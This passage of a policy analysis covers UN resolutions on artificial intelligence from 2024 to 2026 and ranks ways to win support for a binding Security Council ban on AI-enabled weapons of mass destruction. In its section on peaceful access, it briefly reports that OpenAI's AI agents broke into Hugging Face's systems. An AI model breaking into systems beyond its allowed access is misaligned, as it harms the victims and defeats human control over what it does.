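| Text | Sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | 123 co-sponsors, led by the United States and including China | Adopted without a vote |
| Capacity-building, July 2024 | China, with about 140 states in support | Adopted without a vote |
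| Scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Drafted in talks among all members | Adopted by consensus |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | Names put forward by the UN secretary-general | 117 to 2 |
| Support for the panel and the dialogue, November 2026 | Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea, Nicaragua | Approved in committee, 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions |

The United States worked for months on the first AI resolution with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. It also made development a prominent part of a text about safety. According to Computer Weekly's *UN adopts ‘landmark’ resolution on making AI safe and trustworthy* (2024), the Assembly invited states to help developing countries gain "inclusive and equitable access" to digital technology. It also called on states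 to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Developing countries that cared about only one of these provisions still had a reason to sponsor the resolution.

Four months later the Assembly adopted China's resolution, which urged rich countries to close the gap in access. The United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Each government had backed the other's resolution, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, another Associated Press report, described as a sign that both wanted to shape the technology's future.

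In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is open to every state, as well as companies and campaigners. This meets the demand for a seat but gives no say in binding rules, because Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the dialogue as a discussion forum whose co-chairs write summaries. The 40-member panel assesses evidence. Oweke (2026) argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a common factual basis if it combines independence and expertise with political legitimacy. Its preliminary report was ready for the first dialogue, in 2026. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said there that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were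 largely dictating the direction of AI. Several African ministers had told the Council much the same.

By then the United States had changed its position. Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted no when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026. Most US allies voted with the developing countries.

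### The Russian draft

The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on 24 November 2026, the day of the Council's debate. The draft has thirteen paragraphs, according to Russia's mission to the UN, which announced the figure through Russian news agencies. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

The Russian resolution's title expressed support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported that the resolution also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries, and excluded military uses. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according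 to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). India voted for it on the same day that it warned the Security Council about terrorists.

The 79 yes votes were enough because abstentions do not count, but they came from 41 per cent of the UN's members. They do not support the claim by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, that the result showed what most delegations thought. Even if every yes vote except those of Russia and Belarus came from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, at least 64 of the 141 governments in those regions abstained, voted no or did not vote.

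The content alone cannot explain so much reluctance. China's 2024 text was also about access for developing countries, and nobody called for a vote on it. The scientific panel that Russia's draft claimed to support had met only two objections in February. The sponsor must be part of the reason, since many governments do not want to be seen backing a Russian text while Russia is at war in Ukraine. The attack on monopolies may also have put off states that host AI companies or want them to invest. Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* reports the Russian delegation's claim that it had used proposals from regional groups, but the draft had only four co-sponsors. Chumakov said that Western governments objected most to the parts on technology sharing and development aid, though this is the Russian side's account of its opponents' objections.

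The lost consensus was only partly Russia's doing. In November 2025 the same committee approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention; the United States and Argentina voted no (United Nations, 2025). Unanimity on such subjects had already become unlikely, but Russia lost the large majority that a less contentious text could still win.

Texts on military AI have done better than Russia's, even when great powers opposed them. In 2024 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved one by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists an arms race and "proliferation to non-State actors" among the risks named in the text. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military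 Use of AI* (2025) reported that a follow-up passed a year later by 166 to 5, with both the United States and Russia against. A companion text on AI in the command of nuclear weapons received 115 votes, with 44 abstentions. Governments will readily call AI in the hands of armed groups a danger, at least when doing so creates no obligations for them.

### Money for capacity-building

"Capacity-building" covers several things, ranging from cheap workshops for officials to expensive computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed them for the Council in September 2025 as training, reliable public infrastructure, more diverse data, and access to AI tools and computing power. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford who briefed the same meeting, proposed shared computing resources for universities and countries otherwise left out, open datasets in many languages, and fellowships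 across borders. She also wanted researchers to build smaller systems that need less data and equipment, which would lower the cost.

Guterres told members that he had presented a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" the month before, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion. Divided equally, that would give each member of the Group of 77 about $22 million, enough to train many officials but not to build much computing capacity.

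The plan's target does not commit any country to pay. The plan relies on voluntary contributions, as the assistance offered under Resolution 1540 did. In its 2024 resolutions, the Assembly invited and urged rich countries to help but set no sum. Developing countries therefore have wide agreement that someone should pay, but no commitment on who will. After the vote in November 2026, Chumakov said Russia would help countries in need, but he named no amount.

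Developing countries keep asking because of the expected gains from AI. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could bring them a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly closed gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimated a much smaller gain, about 4 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. On either estimate, a government would want electricity and internet connections before an AI regulator.

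### Which UN body should act?

When Latvia took over the Council's presidency in November 2026, its ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that she still expected the subject to stay on the Council's agenda. Latvia and Greece had set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats, which first met on 18 November. A president serves for one month and cannot bind later Councils, but her statement matched what the Council had done since 2023.

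Russia agrees with Brazil that the Council is the wrong place, but for a different reason. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, Russia told the September 2025 meeting that work in the Council would duplicate talks elsewhere. Russia's own draft covered only civilian uses, and it voted against the Assembly's texts on military uses, so in practice it has opposed new rules on military AI in both bodies.

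The United States objects to rules from either body. Under President Biden, it hosted the Council's meeting in December 2024, but in September 2025 its delegate rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that, a year later, the American representative again opposed global governance and the shifting of responsibility to international organisations. President Trump told the General Assembly that same month that fears about AI were vastly overblown, and that his country was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

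At the same Council session, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, language close to the Group of 77's. China is also one of the two leading builders of advanced AI, so a rule that restrained the leaders would restrain Chinese companies too. American opposition has kept any such rule from reaching a vote, so China has not had to show how much restraint it would accept.

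Panama and Sierra Leone want an international framework, but only the Council could bind every state, and the United States would probably veto the text there. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that its members had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. However, he urged governments to use the global dialogue and the scientific panel, rather than the Council, to work towards common standards for advanced systems and shared ways of checking their risks.

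## Which techniques could win support for binding duties on artificial intelligence

Some people want binding rules on AI's most dangerous uses, whichever body writes them. At the Security Council's September 2026 session, Dario Amodei called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Such agreements could be treaties, but a few researchers have proposed that the Council write the rules itself.

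### What researchers have proposed

*New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) proposes widening Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and adding guidelines on carrying out the new provisions. *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (Nicolini) suggests that the Council could either amend the definitions in Resolution 1540 and require national laws on AI-enabled weapons, or adopt a new resolution that also required states to control access to the cloud computing that developers use to train AI systems.

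Simon Cleobury's *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, makes the narrower proposal that the permanent members promise never to use AI in the command and control of their nuclear weapons. The Council would endorse these promises and call on all states to keep humans responsible for decisions to use force.

These proposals contain little about consultation and assistance. Punzi discusses neither. Nicolini writes that the debate must engage "technologically limited states", but she recommends neither a procedure for hearing them nor help with the cost of new laws. Cleobury wants AI companies in the discussions but does not mention help for governments that lack experts. Unlike Resolution 1540, his proposal would have the permanent members accept a limit on themselves before asking anything of others.

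Punzi and Nicolini also disagree about what the law already covers. Punzi thinks an autonomous AI system could count as a "means of delivery" under Resolution 1540 if someone designed it for that purpose. Nicolini replies that AI improves a delivery system without being one. Punzi adds that dual-use technology seems to fall outside the resolution. This is doubtful, because the definition of "related materials" includes technology that "could be used" to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if a treaty, a supplier arrangement or a national list covers it.

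### An illustrative resolution

A hypothetical resolution makes the techniques easier to compare. Suppose the Council decided, under Chapter VII, that every state must make it a crime for non-state actors to use AI to make, or try to make, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Few governments would oppose its aim. Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, finds that nobody has properly worked out when AI amounts to a threat to peace under Article 39. The Council could avoid that question because it already called the spread of these weapons such a threat in Resolution 1540. The paper also finds too little agreement among the permanent members to create a new Council body for AI,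 so the 1540 Committee would be the most likely monitor.

But the ban would add less than it seems to, because paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid non-state actors to develop or manufacture these weapons by any method, and to punish attempts and accomplices. Someone who uses a chatbot to help grow a pathogen for an attack should therefore already be breaking the law in any country that has complied. The illustrative resolution would mainly remove doubt about early steps, such as asking an AI system for a design. Duties on the companies that supply the systems would add much more, but governments would disagree about them much more strongly.

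### Eight techniques, ranked by evidence

This section ranks techniques by how strongly past cases show that they win support, not by how much governments want them. The order, sample clauses and drawbacks are inferences.

| Rank | Technique | Clause in the illustrative resolution | Demand it answers | Cost to sponsors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave out denial measures | No seizure of chips or cut-off of computing services | No "technology denial" | Low | Direct, from one case |
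| 2 | Limit enforcement in writing | Measures against a state "will require" a new decision | Protection from coercion | Low | Fairly good, from narrower texts |
| 3 | Pay for assistance | A named UN office supplies a model law and training within a year | Money and skills | Moderate | Fairly good, from a treaty |
| 4 | Set an end date | Duties lapse after four years unless renewed, while treaty talks proceed | A part in the permanent rules | Moderate | Mixed |
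| 5 | Get the Assembly's endorsement first | The preamble cites an Assembly request | An equal vote | Moderate, mostly delay | Mixed |
| 6 | Consult early | None; regional groups see the draft before the permanent members settle it | A hearing that can change the text | Moderate | Mixed |
| 7 | Guarantee peaceful access | Suppliers give reasons for refusals, and buyers can seek a review | Access to technology | High | Thin |
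| 8 | Put duties on states that host leading developers | Tests before release, incident reports and help for foreign police | A check on powerful states and companies | Very high | Almost none |

**Denial measures** rank first because China agreed to the draft of Resolution 1540 only after the sponsors removed the word "interdict". Nicolini's proposed control of cloud access could draw a similar objection now, for reasons Kim (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence*. A customer can retrain a civilian AI model for military work, so a licensing officer learns little from the stated purpose of a sale and has to judge the buyer instead. If the officer refuses the sale, the buyer's government may conclude that the exporting country sees it as a rival. A resolution aimed at terrorists would then restrict states in practice.

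Sponsors could leave denial measures out of the resolution and keep their own national export controls. Some denial measures would not work yet anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international plans for controlling computing power depend on tools that are not ready for official use, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. But cloud companies can already close a customer's account, so giving up that measure would be a real concession.

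**A written limit on enforcement** could copy the wording of the 2006 resolution on Iran, in which the Council said that "further decisions will be required". Indonesia voted for the use of force against pirates in 2008 after insisting on a text confined to Somalia, so a written limit can probably win over a worried government. But the Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously without one, so sponsors may not need it to win the vote. The limit would matter most later, if one government accused another of sheltering a group that was designing a pathogen with AI and the only evidence was a few files that nobody else could examine.

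The best evidence for **paid assistance** comes from the Montreal Protocol. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. China and India wanted help with the costs and could bargain for it because they were free to stay out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on a fund. No state can stay out of a Chapter VII decision, so the sponsors of the illustrative resolution would be under less pressure to pay.

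The resolution could name UNODA as the provider, record the sponsors' pledges and count each state's deadline for legislating from the day its help arrives. Lawyers and trainers cost far less than the computing centres that some developing countries also want. Sponsors may still refuse. Chesterman, who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments at the 2024 Summit of the Future had "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new institutions.

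**An end date** gives opponents the power to block renewal, as the United States found in 2004 when it could not renew the exemption for peacekeepers. It would also let any permanent member end the duties alone by vetoing a renewal. Criminal laws that parliaments had already passed would stay in force after the Council's order lapsed, which would limit the damage. Algeria wanted parallel treaty talks in 2004 and did not get them, so nobody knows how many governments would be satisfied by talks combined with an end date. Governments that disliked the duties might also stall the talks and wait for the duties to expire.

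The case for **prior endorsement by the General Assembly** rests on Resolution 1373. It drew on a treaty the Assembly had adopted, and states reported on it much faster than on Resolution 1540. The evidence against it is that India objected in 2004 to Council legislation on a subject that its own Assembly resolutions had already covered. The Assembly would therefore have to ask the Council to act, rather than merely adopt a text with the same aim, and many members might not want to encourage the Council in this way.

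It would also be slow. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that governments held extensive open consultations in 2023 and 2024 before adopting the Pact for the Future, whose annex called for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. They adopted it without a vote, despite a late attempt by Russia and five other states to stop it. The Assembly took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

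**Early consultation** ranks only sixth because the public hearing on Resolution 1422 did not save it, and because in 2004 states outside the Council mostly got changes that a Council member also wanted. It would probably be most useful if two or three elected members from different regions wrote the first draft with the sponsors. This would prevent the permanent members from settling a text among themselves, as intended, but each change they accepted might upset a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The Council has not started well. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complains that, apart from member states' delegates, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke at the September 2026 session.

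**Guaranteed peaceful access** has only one good example to support it, India's 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trade ban. An incident in 2026 shows why governments might want more than the preamble of Resolution 1540 gave them. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools faced more restrictions. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had apparently hindered a victim, and a ministry in a poor country would have fewer alternatives.

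Access would not settle who controls the technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could give the Global South checking systems that it "can use but cannot govern". Yet the paper also proposes punishing serious violators with export controls and loss of access to shared computing, so even a plan written with developing countries in mind relies on denying access.

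**Duties on host states** would address Sierra Leone's complaint about the power of a few countries and companies. The closest proposal comes from Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries, which IPS Journal says want mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI. Amodei himself asked the Council for common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents, but Chesterman notes that technology companies tend to accept regulation in theory and oppose each specific proposal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same session that the Council should help countries share good practice rather than "establishing a global regulatory scheme", so the United States would very probably veto these duties.

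The ranking of techniques closely matches how few concessions they require. Sponsors have tried the techniques that require few concessions and mostly avoided those that require many, so evidence for peaceful access and host-state duties is thin partly because the permanent members would not accept them. This lack of evidence does not show that those techniques would fail.

### How three kinds of government might react

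These reactions are inferences from what governments have said and done on Resolution 1540 and on AI, not positions they have announced.

A state with no large developer and few regulators, such as Belize or Liberia, would probably accept the illustrative resolution but be slow to carry it out. Adding an offence to a criminal code is easy if someone supplies the wording. Enforcing it is harder, because police who suspected a local group would need the group's exchanges with an AI system, which a foreign company would usually hold. Paid assistance could help get the law passed, but police could seldom use the law unless the states hosting those companies had to answer their requests. An invitation to comment on drafts would help little if the country's mission in New York had only one diplomat for the whole subject. The sponsors would do better to approach its regional group with a short text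 and a budget.

India would probably support the ban but dispute the Council's right to impose it, as it did with Resolution 1540 in 2004. Leaving out denial measures would meet part of India's complaint about export controls, but countries could still apply their own. If the resolution placed host-state duties only on today's leading countries, it would create two permanent classes of state, which is India's old objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the duties depended instead on how capable a system was, Indian companies would come under them as they caught up. India might accept duties based on capability in return for guaranteed access to chips and models. A hearing alone would not win its support, because it wants a permanent seat on the Council.

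Brazil has said that AI belongs in the General Assembly, so the Assembly's endorsement before a Council vote would answer that objection most directly. Without it, sponsors could expect a yes vote followed by years of complaints, as with Resolution 1540 in 2004.

Among states facing export controls, China matters most because it has a veto. CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reported that China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and putting up technological barriers. He also wanted international rules flexible enough for each country to write its own regulations. A criminal ban that left the details to national law would give him that flexibility, and China has no reason to want terrorists to have pathogens. It would probably insist on removing any denial measure, ask for stronger wording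 on peaceful access, and accept host-state duties only if they bound American companies equally.

Iran has the same complaint about export controls but no veto, and the sponsors of Resolution 1540 refused most of what it asked for. Iran would also scrutinize the definition of a non-state actor. Under Resolution 1540's definition, a company that buys restricted chips with its own government's approval would fall outside the ban because it acts under state authority. A supplier that wanted to stop such purchases would be tempted to stretch the definition. Kim concludes that governments need to agree on how to tell state from non-state actors before they tighten controls on AI.

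### How far the comparison with Resolution 1540 holds

The illustrative resolution is close to the most favourable case for the comparison, because it deals with weapons that long-standing treaties already restrict, and few people defend a private right to make nerve agents. A resolution on AI and disinformation, or on AI and jobs, would have no such treaties behind it.

The gap in the law is smaller than in 2004, though, because Resolution 1540 now fills most of it. A government could fairly ask why the Council needs to legislate again, especially when many states have still not fully carried out their duties under that resolution.

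AI is also harder to define than a centrifuge. In 2020 the American government issued a rule controlling exports of certain software for analysing geographical images. Kim explains that the rule's criteria included a standard image-recognition technique, and that companies such as ride-hailing services objected because they used that technique every day. The illustrative ban would mostly avoid this problem, because the offence depends on making a weapon, not on the kind of software involved. Host-state duties would face it, because someone would have to decide which systems to test.

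The biggest difference is that AI is concentrated in a few countries. In 2004 the Council had a reason to bind every state, because laboratories and chemical plants that a terrorist might exploit exist almost everywhere. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and careful controls on them might protect everyone better than criminal laws in 193 states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the large role of such private actors and the speed of AI development among the standard criticisms of copying nuclear institutions. Nicolini points out, however, that anyone can copy or leak a model across the world at very little cost. Once a dangerous system is free to download, the offender could be in any country, so a universal ban becomes more useful. The case for binding every state is therefore likely to get stronger as the technology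 spreads.

### Would only a treaty or the Assembly do?

A sceptic can accept all eight techniques and still argue that none would be enough. Algeria and Switzerland tolerated Council legislation in 2004 as an exception. Such governments would see a text on AI, even one limited to weapons, as the first step towards Council rules on the technology itself. New assurances would not help much, because these governments have seen a committee with a two-year term last more than two decades.

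The Security Council would also be the wrong body to make these rules, because the United States and China lead the AI industry and could veto any duty on themselves while voting for duties on others. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none. A Council resolution would also leave most states out of the decision, but it would legally bind them. Consulting them beforehand would not give them the right to refuse, as a treaty does, or an equal vote, as the General Assembly does.

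Many governments already seem to think this way. Four Council members issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* explains that they avoided taking positions on AI governance because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in it. IPS Journal reports that many members said in September 2026 that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

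Supporters of Council action reply that the alternatives are too slow or too weak. Yoshua Bengio told the September session that the dangers were "real and imminent". Assembly texts are not binding, and a group could avoid a treaty by working in a country that had not joined it. Cleobury thought the Council could agree on a resolution "relatively quickly", but he was describing promises by the permanent members, not laws for everyone. Nicolini expects that a new resolution could take years. Resolution 1540 took seven months, at a time when the permanent members disagreed much less than they do now.

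A treaty can also burden states that do not join it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI far more capable than people, would deny those states certain access. Its parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of such AI there. A government outside that treaty could have more to fear from it than from a Council resolution that denied no access and set a written limit on enforcement.

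The sceptic has the stronger argument on general rules for AI, where no emergency would justify excluding most countries from the vote. The two sides are closer on the narrow ban, but urgency strengthens the case for Council action less than it seems to, because the most urgent controls are those on the few leading developers, and their home governments could impose them without a resolution. Urgency does justify a temporary ban, with funded assistance and an end date, while governments negotiate a permanent replacement.

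Sponsors may not have long to do this properly. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis. If someone killed many people with a weapon made using AI, the Council would probably act as it did in September 2001, within weeks and without an open debate.
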